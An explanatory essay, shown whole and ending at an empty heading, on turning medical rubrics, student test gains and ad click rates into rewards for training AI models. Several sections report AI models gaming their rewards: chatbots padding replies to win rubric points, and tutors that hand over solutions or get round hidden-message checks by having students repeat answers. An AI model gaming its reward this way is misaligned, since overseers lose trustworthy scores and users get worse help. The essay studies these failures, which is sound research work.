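HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics to test chatbots on medical advice. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide from a UK government collection of AI tests, a group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for each of the 5,000 health conversations. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, count 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

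Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something a good reply should do, and negative points penalise something harmful or unhelpful. A separate AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, acts as the grader. It receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets that criterion. The score for the reply is

(points of all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points)

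HealthBench averages these scores over all conversations.

### Two replies about chest pain

Suppose a man writes that he has had pressure in his chest for half an hour and feels sick. Reply A tells him, in dense medical language, to call an ambulance and not to drive, but adds that the cause is probably indigestion. Reply B explains clearly which symptoms point to a heart attack and suggests seeing a doctor tomorrow. An invented rubric might look like this:

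| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Tells him not to drive himself | 4 | Yes | No |
| Explains which symptoms point to a heart attack | 3 | No | Yes |
| Is clear and easy to follow | 3 | No | Yes |
| Says the pain is probably indigestion | −6 | Yes | No |

The positive points add up to 20. Reply A gets 10 + 4 − 6 = 8 points, or 40%, and reply B gets 3 + 3 = 6 points, or 30%.

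Suppose another physician gives 8 points for the ambulance and 5 for clarity. The positive points still add up to 20, but A now gets 6 points (30%) and B gets 8 (40%). The order reverses even though every yes-or-no answer is the same. Keeping the original points and raising the penalty from 6 to 9 would also put B ahead, by 30% to 25%.

A third reply says in clear language that the pain is probably indigestion, and nothing else. It gets 3 − 6 = −3 points, or −15%. Inspect Evals allows negative scores for single replies and only stops the overall average from falling below zero. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a version that raises every negative score to zero. Used as a reward, that version would give a harmful reply the same score as a merely useless one.

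### Why an ambulance is worth 10 points

The rubric makes part of the judgment easier because a grader can check whether a reply tells the man to call an ambulance without deciding what a 6 out of 10 means. But the reply's text doesn't determine how many points each criterion should be worth. Someone has to choose 10 for that advice and 3 for clarity, as Zhao and colleagues had to choose −60 for a patient's death. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, criticises HealthBench for weighting its criteria without a transparent rationale.

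Giving every criterion the same weight is still a choice of weights. With one point for each criterion, and minus one for the indigestion claim, reply A would get 25% and reply B 50%. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes the same problem, in which several minor points of style together outweigh factual correctness.

Adding points also lets a reply make up for a serious failure by meeting other criteria. A reply that met every other positive criterion but never mentioned an ambulance would still get 50% under the original weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes checking rubrics for this by calculating how much of the score a reply keeps after failing one essential criterion.

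Zheng and colleagues' Chinese medical test has 30 equally weighted criteria per case, and a reply that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit. They chose that threshold because physicians' written answers met about 10 criteria on average. A reply can pass while missing the most important criterion, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious different errors are. Writing each case took a physician roughly 8 to 16 hours.

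The exact weights matter less when the aim is to rank chatbots over many tasks. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI models on investment banking work, changing the weights moved no model more than one place in the ranking. But training usually compares replies to the same request, and there the weights can determine which reply scores higher.

HealthBench's formula also gives every conversation the same maximum score. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes that each conversation has equal weight, however many criteria it has. A perfect answer about chest pain therefore counts as much as a perfect answer about dandruff. Whitfill and Slocum made the same assumption of equal stakes when they rescaled raters' payments.

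### Physicians against each other and the grader

OpenAI also collected physicians' own verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, covering 29,511 cases. Each case paired one reply with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two people guessing "met" at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement was only about 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

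GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with a range of 55% to 75% for both. Its macro F1 score was 0.709. This measure gives equal importance to "met" and "not met" verdicts, and 1 is perfect. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the type of conversation, while a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. (The range of 55% to 75% probably refers to F1 scores too, because the physicians' plain agreement was higher.)

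Emergency advice was one of the more disputed subjects. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of those cases, compared with 19.2% of cases about how much a reply should hedge. It is easier to check whether a reply mentions an ambulance than to agree on whether the situation calls for one. Many of the shared criteria seem to require the harder kind of judgment, since a panel of three AI models classified 70% of criteria as normative rather than factual or procedural.

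Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Yes-or-no criteria may therefore remove much of the variation in how people use a rating scale, which makes ratings hard to combine, even though people still disagree about individual replies.

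Some of the disagreement among physicians may be avoidable. They split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked relevant information, compared with 13.4% where the medical answer itself was uncertain. The second rate was about the same as when nothing was uncertain. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### From checklist to reward

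*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubric scores to train a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B. The chatbot wrote 16 replies to each question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored them. Physicians' rubrics are expensive, so AI models wrote most of the rubrics, usually from a reference answer.

The best version scored up to 31% higher (in relative terms) on HealthBench than a chatbot trained on a single overall rating from 1 to 10. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with no rubric, the gain was up to 7%.

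Part of that advantage came from the reference answers. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. Their results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reward | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added about 8 points without reference answers and 4 with them. Physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, close to the best result from AI-written rubrics. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, judging by the standard errors that Inspect Evals reports.

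Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better than a weighted sum, which gave 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Removing the importance labels did no harm (38.8% without them and 37.2% with them). The main benefit may therefore have come from telling the grader what to look for, rather than from the weights.

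Later work found more benefit from involving physicians. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training on AI-drafted rubrics raised a model's HealthBench score from about 41% to 46.9%, while training on physician-revised rubrics raised it to 51.0%.

The choice of grader also matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same chatbot with five different graders and found that the results varied substantially. Averaging the graders' scores did no better than using the best grader alone. Their method, which gives more weight to confident graders and ignores replies on which the graders strongly disagree, did better than any single grader on both HealthBench and GPQA Diamond.

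### Collecting points without improving

A chatbot can raise its rubric score by exploiting the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then used three leading models from different companies to check the graders' verdicts. They measured how often all three models rejected the credit for criteria that a chatbot had just begun to satisfy, according to its grader.

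During training, the rejected share of new medical credits rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The chatbot trained with the weak grader also reached its best HealthBench score partway through, then lost a quarter of its gain. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their chatbots and to grade them on HealthBench, so their results call for some caution.

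Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. Most often, they marked a two-part criterion as met when the reply satisfied only one part, for example by giving a dose without explaining it. They also credited claims that the reply only implied, and accepted passages just because they were on the right topic.

Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse replies. After medical training with the stronger grader, the three leading models chose the trained chatbot over the original on 85.8% of requests when they judged by the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

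A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts a good answer needs is easier than listing every way an answer could go wrong. With rubrics weighted this way, a chatbot can gain points by adding material, and the trained chatbots did write longer replies with more claims, including more false ones. The researchers found a similar pattern on HealthBench, where 76.1% of the weight rewards inclusion.

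This evidence is correlational, and the AI judges that preferred the original chatbot may have their own biases. But the problem probably isn't limited to one set of rubrics. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a newer test with 525 questions from clinicians, adjusts its scores for reply length.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether grading with rubrics detects medical errors. They took chatbot replies to HealthBench questions, inserted one error into each, and graded the original and altered versions. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high barely changed the score. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered replies, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment.

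Ties were the most common result. With a tie counted as half a success, the rubrics identified the original reply as better 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wrong doses were among the errors rubrics caught least often, though clinicians readily agreed that these errors mattered. A rubric can catch a wrong dose if it states the right one, but physicians can't anticipate every drug a chatbot might mention.

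Farrow and colleagues tested a checker that searches for evidence on each claim, using 380 pairs of replies that the rubric had scored equally. The checker picked out the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors the rubric had missed. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original replies, and nobody checked how many of those claims were real errors.

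*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent chatbots from exploiting rubrics during training. The method randomly leaves out some criteria at every step, so that the chatbot never trains on the same rubric twice (*RubricArmor*, 2026). That may make the grader's weaknesses harder to exploit, but it can't add penalties missing from the full rubric.

### Steady graders with different standards

An AI grader can give an essay almost the same score every time and still be much too harsh. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 models as essay graders in a pre-registered study, with the main hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Each model scored 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times. The rubric gave up to 200 points for each of five skills, for a maximum of 1,000.

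The scores were highly repeatable. On a measure where 1 means a grader always repeats its scores exactly, nine of the models reached at least 0.80 with a single score per essay. The other three reached that level when two scores per essay were averaged. Part of the remaining variation came from a setting that makes a model's output more random. With that setting at zero, the cheaper models reached 0.90 to 1.00.

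But some models graded much more harshly than others. On the same essays, Meta's Llama 3.3 gave scores that averaged 30 points above the human scores, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. On a separate set of English essays, two trained human graders differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the AI graders' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it.

Correlations with human scores don't reveal this problem, because adding or subtracting a constant leaves a correlation unchanged. All 12 models' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. In the formula for a rater's calibration, these models have a small e (the error that changes from one occasion to the next) but very different values of a (their leniency).

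The consequences are serious when a score has to pass a fixed threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays had passing human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap models. Adjusting its scores using 100 human-graded essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite failing human scores, so the model still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. The adjustment corrected the model's average harshness, but the model still ranked the essays differently from the human graders.

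In the usual kind of training, a grader that is equally harsh on every reply does no damage, but mistakes about which reply is better matter, and so does changing the grader partway through. Scores for the same essays fell by 133 points when Sunkavalli switched graders from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Scoring 20 essays with both versions would usually be enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but detecting the smallest, a 19-point shift, would take about 100 essays.

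## Test scores as rewards for an AI tutor

Unlike an essay, a maths test comes with an answer key, so two markers using the same key will give the same score. If a student solves four problems out of ten before a lesson and seven afterwards, the lesson can get a reward of 3 without anyone rating it. Tutoring therefore looks like a good case for replacing raters with a measurement.

The easiest way for an AI tutor to get a correct answer from a student is to tell them the answer. Researchers have designed several rewards meant to prevent this.

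### Rewarding the next correct reply

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, judge each message from the tutor by the reply it is likely to get. They started from a collection of conversations in which paid workers played the tutor and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played a student who had made a mistake. At each point they gathered four possible tutor messages, one from the human and three from AI models of different sizes. Each message got the score

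λ·y + (1 − λ)·r

Here y is the probability, predicted by another model, that the student's next reply will be correct, and r is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching against a rubric, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weight λ was normally 0.5. When two messages' scores differed by more than 0.1, the researchers counted the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then used DPO to train a small Llama model on about 9,700 such pairs.

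The trained tutor's messages had a predicted 65% chance of getting a correct reply, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. The trained tutor did about as well as GPT-4o on the teaching rubric.

In one conversation, a student calculating the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half dozen forgets to subtract the cost. The human tutor points out the mistake and says to try again, which gives a 33% chance of a correct reply. The chance is 59% when GPT-4o works out the profit on half a dozen itself and asks for the total, and 84% when the trained tutor asks what $50 divided by 2 is. Both AI messages got 10 out of 10 on the rubric, so their overall scores would be about 0.80 and 0.92, far enough apart to count as a preference.

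Scarlatos and colleagues found that their tutor raised its score mainly by posing more manageable tasks. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but an easier question raises y whether or not the student learns anything. The rubric limits this by giving credit for useful guidance and penalising tutors that give away the final answer.

The 65% also comes from the same predictor that supplied the training scores. Two university students ranked messages by how likely each was to get a correct reply, and on average they ranked the trained tutor's messages highest. But their rankings correlated at only 0.06 with each other and 0.08 with the predictor's.

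### Solving the problem after the lesson

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, wait until the lesson is over. Their tutor, a small Qwen model, discusses a maths problem with a Llama model that plays the student. The conversation lasts up to 16 messages. The student then attempts the same problem several times, with the whole conversation still in view. The reward is

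s + (q − 1)·λ

where s is the share of correct attempts and q is 1 if AI judges accept the teaching and 0 if any of them rejects it. A rejected lesson therefore loses λ. The judges check whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful.

The results depended heavily on λ:

| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Lessons that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
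| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten lessons, and the student only had to copy it.

Suppose the student succeeds 90% of the time after being told the answer and 60% of the time after a series of hints. With a penalty of 0.2 for giving away the answer, telling still gets the higher reward (0.7 against 0.6). Any penalty above 0.3 reverses the order. The designer has to decide how much lower a success rate to accept in order to avoid giving away the answer, which can't be determined from the answer key.

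### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

In October 2026 a group at ETH Zurich tried to fix the test instead of the penalty. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) test the student on a variant of the problem that the lesson never covered, so remembering the first answer doesn't help. For example, after a lesson on the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, the student has to find the sum for 34,034, which is 50. During the test, the researchers also replace every message from the tutor with "(hidden)", so the student can consult only what it wrote itself.

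The student, again a Llama model, attempts the new problem 16 times before the lesson and 16 times after it. If p₀ is its success rate before and p₁ its rate after, the gain is

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

when the student improves, and simply p₁ − p₀ when it doesn't. A student who goes from 4 correct attempts to 10 has a gain of 0.375/0.75, or 0.5. One who goes from 8 to 12 also has a gain of 0.5, because both have closed half the gap to a perfect score. In raw points the first student improved more. So even when the score arrives already counted, somebody has to decide which improvements are equally valuable.

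Two yes-or-no checks by an AI judge replace the adjustable penalty. A lesson fails if the tutor makes a mathematical error or leaves a student's error uncorrected, or if it gives away the solution. Any failed lesson gets a reward of −0.2, whatever the student's gain. The reward also shrinks when the tutor writes or reasons at too great a length. Giving away the solution should no longer raise the student's gain, so the penalty doesn't have to be balanced against that gain. Macina and colleagues used the same settings for tutors of four sizes.

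If the student's success rate falls from 50% to 25% after an acceptable lesson, the formula gives a reward of −0.25, which is oddly lower than the reward for giving the solution away.

### Teaching and telling earn the same reward

The researchers then removed one part of the design at a time, using their smallest tutor. They tested every version on new problems with the tutor's words hidden:

| Version trained | Student's gain | Lessons that handed over the solution | Wins against a human teacher's message |
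|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the judge's checks | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| With the tutor's words visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| With the same problem as the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

(A reward model for teaching quality, not a person, decided the wins in the last column. The 13% is unreliable, because 27% of that tutor's messages arrived empty and an empty message can't give anything away.)

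The gains are all within the margin of error of each other. Without the judge's checks, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, and the student did just as well on the new problem. Hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem removed the advantage of giving away the solution, but doing so still earned as much learning reward as teaching, so training on that reward alone did not discourage it.

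During development, Macina and colleagues also saw some tutors get around the hiding by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which put it into the student's own messages. Others said almost nothing and received the reward for progress the student made alone. That progress can be considerable. Two older tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of lessons still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while the competent tutors produced gains of only 0.19 to 0.29.

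Each version in the table comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. But the jump from 31% to 61% is large, and it means the design still relies on an AI judge for the most important distinction. Such judges have the weaknesses of checklist grading. The largest trained tutor gave away the solution in 9% of lessons, the same rate as before training.

### Students who are programs

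All of these students are simulated, so no real pupil's test score entered any of the three rewards. Scarlatos and colleagues say at the outset that this is the main limitation of their work, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues note that they have not validated their tutor with real students. A simulated score is a proxy for a real pupil's score, which is a proxy for what the pupil has learned.

The Llama student's parameters never change, so its only record of a lesson is the text of the conversation. Unlike a person, it can't forget the method over the following days.

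One great advantage of simulated students is that researchers can reset them, whereas a real pupil can have a first lesson on fractions only once. The ETH group gave the same simulated student 16 different lessons on the same problem and tested it 16 times after each lesson, with no attempt affecting the next. Comparing those lessons with each other keeps differences between students out of the reward. Simulation is also fast. A typical training run of 25,600 lessons took 10 to 12 hours.

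Macina and colleagues did not ask their simulated student to act confused, so its errors are real, but they may not be the ones a 13-year-old makes. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 papers, reports that comparisons still find differences between simulated students and real learners in what they say, the mistakes they make and how they learn.

*StudentSim* (2026) still uses a simulated student, but trains it on data from real learners. The tutor's reward is the score of the student's revised answer minus the score of the previous one. Experts judged the resulting tutor more accurate and more personalised than one trained with a student simulated by prompting alone. This result is encouraging, but it relies on expert opinion, which test scores were supposed to replace.

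### Tests taken by real people

Trials with real students show why it matters whether help is available during the test. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), students with an AI tutor averaged 99.6% on homework, compared with 96.6% for students without one, but their midterm exam scores did not differ significantly. Homework done with the tutor available is like a test where the student can still see the tutor's words. A developer who used homework marks as rewards would have credited the tutor with an improvement that the exam didn't detect.

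Other trials have found gains on later work. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes one that Google and the maths platform Eedi ran with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils helped by Google's tutoring model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 adults on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for graduate school. Between two tests, participants spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. They took the second test straight afterwards, without help. Scores rose by about 6 percentage points more with AI tutoring than with the videos, and the gains from AI and human tutors were statistically equivalent. Video watchers still gained 7.8 points, perhaps from practice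 and reviewing their mistakes on the first test. More than half of the average gain with an AI tutor would therefore have happened without the tutoring. The study did not check whether the gains lasted.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these trials, in which 770 high-school students in Taipei took a five-month programming course. All the students had the same chatbot. Half got practice problems in a fixed sequence, and for the other half an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written final exam, taken without digital devices.

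That algorithm used reinforcement learning, but the exam score only measured whether its choice of problems had worked and was not its reward. The algorithm estimated each student's mastery from their attempts and their conversations with the chatbot, then planned the sequence of problems that it predicted would raise performance most.

None of these trials used its test scores to train the tutor. In the work on preference training and reinforcement learning that Adak and colleagues review, the training signal depends on an AI judge, a reward model or a simulated student. Of the 88 papers they reviewed, only 10 measured learning in real people, and only one measured delayed retention or transfer to new material.

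Researchers have used real test scores to train a simpler kind of tutor, which chooses between a few fixed moves, whereas a chatbot has to choose every word. Around 2011, Min Chi and colleagues had a physics program choose at random between telling students the next step and asking them for it. They then used the students' gains between two tests as rewards, to learn when the program should tell and when it should ask.

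### How noisy one pupil's gain is

A test can be fairly reliable and still give an unreliable measure of improvement. Suppose pupils take one test before a lesson and another after it, and that scores on each have a variance of 1. (Variance is a measure of how widely scores spread.) If both tests have a reliability of 0.8, real differences between pupils account for 0.8 of that variance and error accounts for 0.2. Suppose also that the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of the gains is then

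1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8

The errors on the two tests are independent, so their variances add up to 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4. The remaining 0.4 of the variance in gains comes from real differences in how much pupils improved, so the reliability of the gain is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

Subtracting one score from the other removes most of what made each test reliable. Strong pupils do well both times, and that stable difference cancels out, while the errors don't. For two tests with equal spread, reliability R and correlation c, the reliability of the gain is

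(R − c) / (1 − c)

If the correlation rises to 0.7, reliability falls to a third. A short lesson may leave pupils ranked in nearly the same order as before, which makes the correlation high. Gains therefore tend to be least reliable over the short periods that would be most convenient for training.

Even a perfectly measured gain depends on more than the lesson. Some students improve more because they slept well or already half knew the method. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, individual gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points, much larger than the 6-point benefit of AI tutoring. If gains follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student with an AI tutor would gain more than a randomly chosen student who watched videos only about 60% of the time.

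Gains can still be used as rewards despite this noise, because it averages out over enough students if lessons are assigned at random. But training depends on detecting much smaller differences than the one between having a tutor and not having one. Reliably detecting a two-point difference between two tutors would take about 1,000 students for each. The study had between 153 and 179 students for each of 12 AI tutors, and its results did not distinguish the 12 from one another.

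The participants received $50 each, so replacing the 25,600 simulated lessons in one ETH training run with real ones would cost about $1.3 million in payments alone. Each real lesson would still give only one noisy measurement of the gain, while the simulation gives an average over 16 attempts.

### One reward for a whole lesson

A score at the end of a lesson also doesn't show which part of the lesson helped. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues give each lesson a single reward and apply it equally to everything the tutor wrote. Suppose a tutor sends eight messages, and the sixth asks a question that makes the method clear to the student. If the lesson scores higher than others on the same problem, training makes all eight messages more likely, including any that confused the student. Good questions should appear more often in successful lessons, so over thousands of lessons training should gradually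 favor them. But this takes far more lessons than rewarding each message separately would.

The problem gets worse as the course gets longer. In Taipei, students typically solved 15 problems in each of ten modules, so credit for a single exam score would have to be divided among about 150 choices of problem and everything the chatbot wrote. That is a good reason to plan with estimates of mastery that can be updated after every problem, as Chung and colleagues did.

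Scarlatos and colleagues avoid the delay by looking only at the student's next reply, but the tutor can then earn more reward by asking easier questions. Adak and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which frequent rewards are easier to learn from but also easier to exploit.

Testing students too early can also make a tutor lose good teaching habits. The ETH group's largest tutor learned to ask students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often (21.8% of its teaching moves, up from 9.0%), although the reward had no term for this. But it stopped setting independent work. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help so that students can solve later problems alone, but this training didn't include any later problems.

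### What the score leaves out

A reward based only on test scores does not measure how the pupil feels about the lesson. Encouragement made up about 2% of the ETH tutor's moves both before and after training, and the researchers note that the reward gives no incentive for it.

With real pupils this probably affects the scores too. The Taipei students whose problems the algorithm chose spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, and in a statistical analysis, this extra engagement accounted for nearly all of their advantage in the exam. Chung and colleagues caution that the analysis can't prove cause and effect. If it is right, much of a tutor's value lies in keeping pupils working, and a tutor can't learn to do that from a simulated student that never gets bored.

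The score also leaves out time. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a tutor that stepped in after each mistake and guided students to the right answer with questions. The tutor improved learning on the skills they practised, made them more interested and reduced their frustration, but they spent nearly twice as long practising. A reward based on the final score would count only the improvement in learning. To include the other effects, a designer would have to convert each into marks, for example by deciding how many marks an hour of a student's time is worth.

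Using a test score as a reward can also change what the score measures. Northcutt and colleagues never showed their tutors the second test, so the tutors could not coach students on its questions. That protection would weaken if developers reused the same test during training. A tutor that happened to drill the right questions would get a higher reward and learn to drill them more often, even if it never saw the test. Developers would have to keep writing new questions of equal difficulty, which is easier for arithmetic than for history essays.

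## Clicks and sales as rewards for advertising text

A lesson with a real pupil produces one noisy test score, but thousands of people may see the same advertisement on Facebook, and each either clicks on it or doesn't. The click rate (clicks divided by views) is therefore already an average over many people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, which owns Facebook, used click rates to train a program that writes advertisements.

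The program, AdLlama, suggests rewordings. An advertiser types in a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and chooses up to five versions to run. An earlier program, which Meta released in November 2023, learned by imitating advertisements that a larger AI model had rewritten, whether or not they attracted customers.

### Seven million pairs of texts

A click rate depends on the picture, the product and the audience as well as the text, so a dull text with a good photograph may get more clicks than a clever one without. Many advertisers had already tried several texts of their own for one advertisement without changing anything else. Jiang and colleagues took texts with at least 2,000 views, paired those from the same advertisement, and marked the one in each pair with the higher click rate as preferred. This gave them about 7 million pairs, which they used to train a reward model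 with the Bradley-Terry formula.

AdLlama then wrote new texts and learned to make this quantity as large as possible:

reward − β · (distance from the original program) − α · (length of the text)

The researchers added the last term because the program tended to write texts that were too long. The middle term discourages it from changing too much. Even with these terms, after enough training the reward kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers chose which version to keep by checking the texts with a second reward model, trained on different data, and by asking a few people for their preferences.

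On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher click rate about 57% of the time. This is better than it sounds because the labels are noisy. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views. They would average 62 and 66 clicks, but chance typically moves each count by about 8. The better text would have the higher measured rate only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would score about 64% on pairs like this. The limit is higher for pairs with more views or bigger differences in click rate.

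Jiang and colleagues argue that the pairs let them attribute any difference in clicks to the text. This is true if the same kinds of people saw both texts. But Meta's tool also searches for the text that works best, which can affect who sees each text, so some differences in clicks may come from the audience.

### Why pairs worked better than rates

The researchers also trained a reward model to predict each text's click rate directly. This model was worse at predicting which of two similar texts would do better, even though a click rate contains more information than a record of which text won.

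The likely reason is that click rates differ much more between advertisements than between two wordings of one advertisement. Suppose a restaurant's two texts get 5.0% and 5.2%, and an estate agent's two texts get 1.0% and 1.1%. A model could predict 5.1% for both restaurant texts and 1.05% for both estate agent texts. This would remove 99.8% of the squared error left by predicting the overall average for all four, even though the model only distinguishes the restaurant from the estate agent and can't predict which wording is better.

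In symbols, a text's measured rate is roughly

rate = a + t + e

where a is the effect of everything the texts share, t is the effect of the wording, and e is chance. Subtracting one text's rate from the other's cancels a, just as comparing two replies cancels a rater's leniency. Training on pairs forces the reward model to look for t. A model trained on raw rates mostly learns a, and can't even learn that properly, because it reads the text without seeing the photograph.

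The rates caused trouble because they mixed the effect of wording with everything else, not because they were numbers. One could train on each text's rate minus the average rate for all the texts of the same advertisement. This would cancel a and still record how much better one text did. Jiang and colleagues compared only pairs and raw rates, so they did not test this.

### Ten weeks on Facebook

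From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation program. Advertisers could edit the suggestions or ignore them. Over ten weeks, they created about 640,000 ad variations.

The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama than with the imitation program, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. This estimate comes from a model that adjusts for each advertiser's earlier click rate and other characteristics. Dividing all clicks by all views gives 3.04% for the imitation program and 3.44% for AdLlama, a 13% difference. AdLlama probably did increase clicks. If the two programs were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the adjusted one about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). The size of the increase is uncertain, with a margin of error running from an improvement of less than 1% to one of about 13%.

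Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations (19.9 on average, up from 16.8), but not more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also make the main result harder to interpret, because Facebook favours the variations that perform best, and having more to choose from could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better.

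The test compared two AI programs, so it doesn't show whether either one writes better than the advertisers themselves.

### Waiting for purchases

Jiang and colleagues say that purchases are the real goal for advertisers, but that their study used clicks as a proxy because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

A standard calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a 6.7% improvement (statisticians call this 80% power), using the usual 5% threshold for significance. If p is the rate for the old version, the number of views needed for each version is about

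2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / (0.067 · p)²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. If we assume that 1% of views lead to a click and 0.02% lead to a purchase, the results are:

| Outcome | Assumed rate | Views needed per version | Expected clicks or purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1% | 346,000 | about 3,500 |
| Purchase | 0.02% | 17.5 million | about 3,500 |

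The test needs about 3,500 events, whether it counts clicks or purchases. Purchases are fifty times rarer than clicks in this example, so a test that counts purchases needs fifty times as many views.

Training doesn't require certainty about each pair, because errors partly average out over millions of pairs. But purchases would provide little signal. At 2,000 views, a text would get 0.4 purchases on average, and more than half of all pairs would tie, mostly at zero. If we split the ties evenly, a text that sells 6.7% better would win only 51% of the time. At a 1% click rate, a text that attracts 6.7% more clicks would win 58% of the time.

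Clicks are an imperfect reward because they may not lead to purchases. Suppose one text states the price of a sofa and gets 1,000 clicks and 20 purchases from 100,000 views. Another hides the price and gets 1,067 clicks, but only 18 purchases because many visitors leave when they see what the sofa costs. A reward based on clicks favours the second text. AdLlama's test measured clicks, views, advertisements and variations, but not purchases. But Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which assumes that the extra visitors buy about as often as the others.

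### From purchases to revenue

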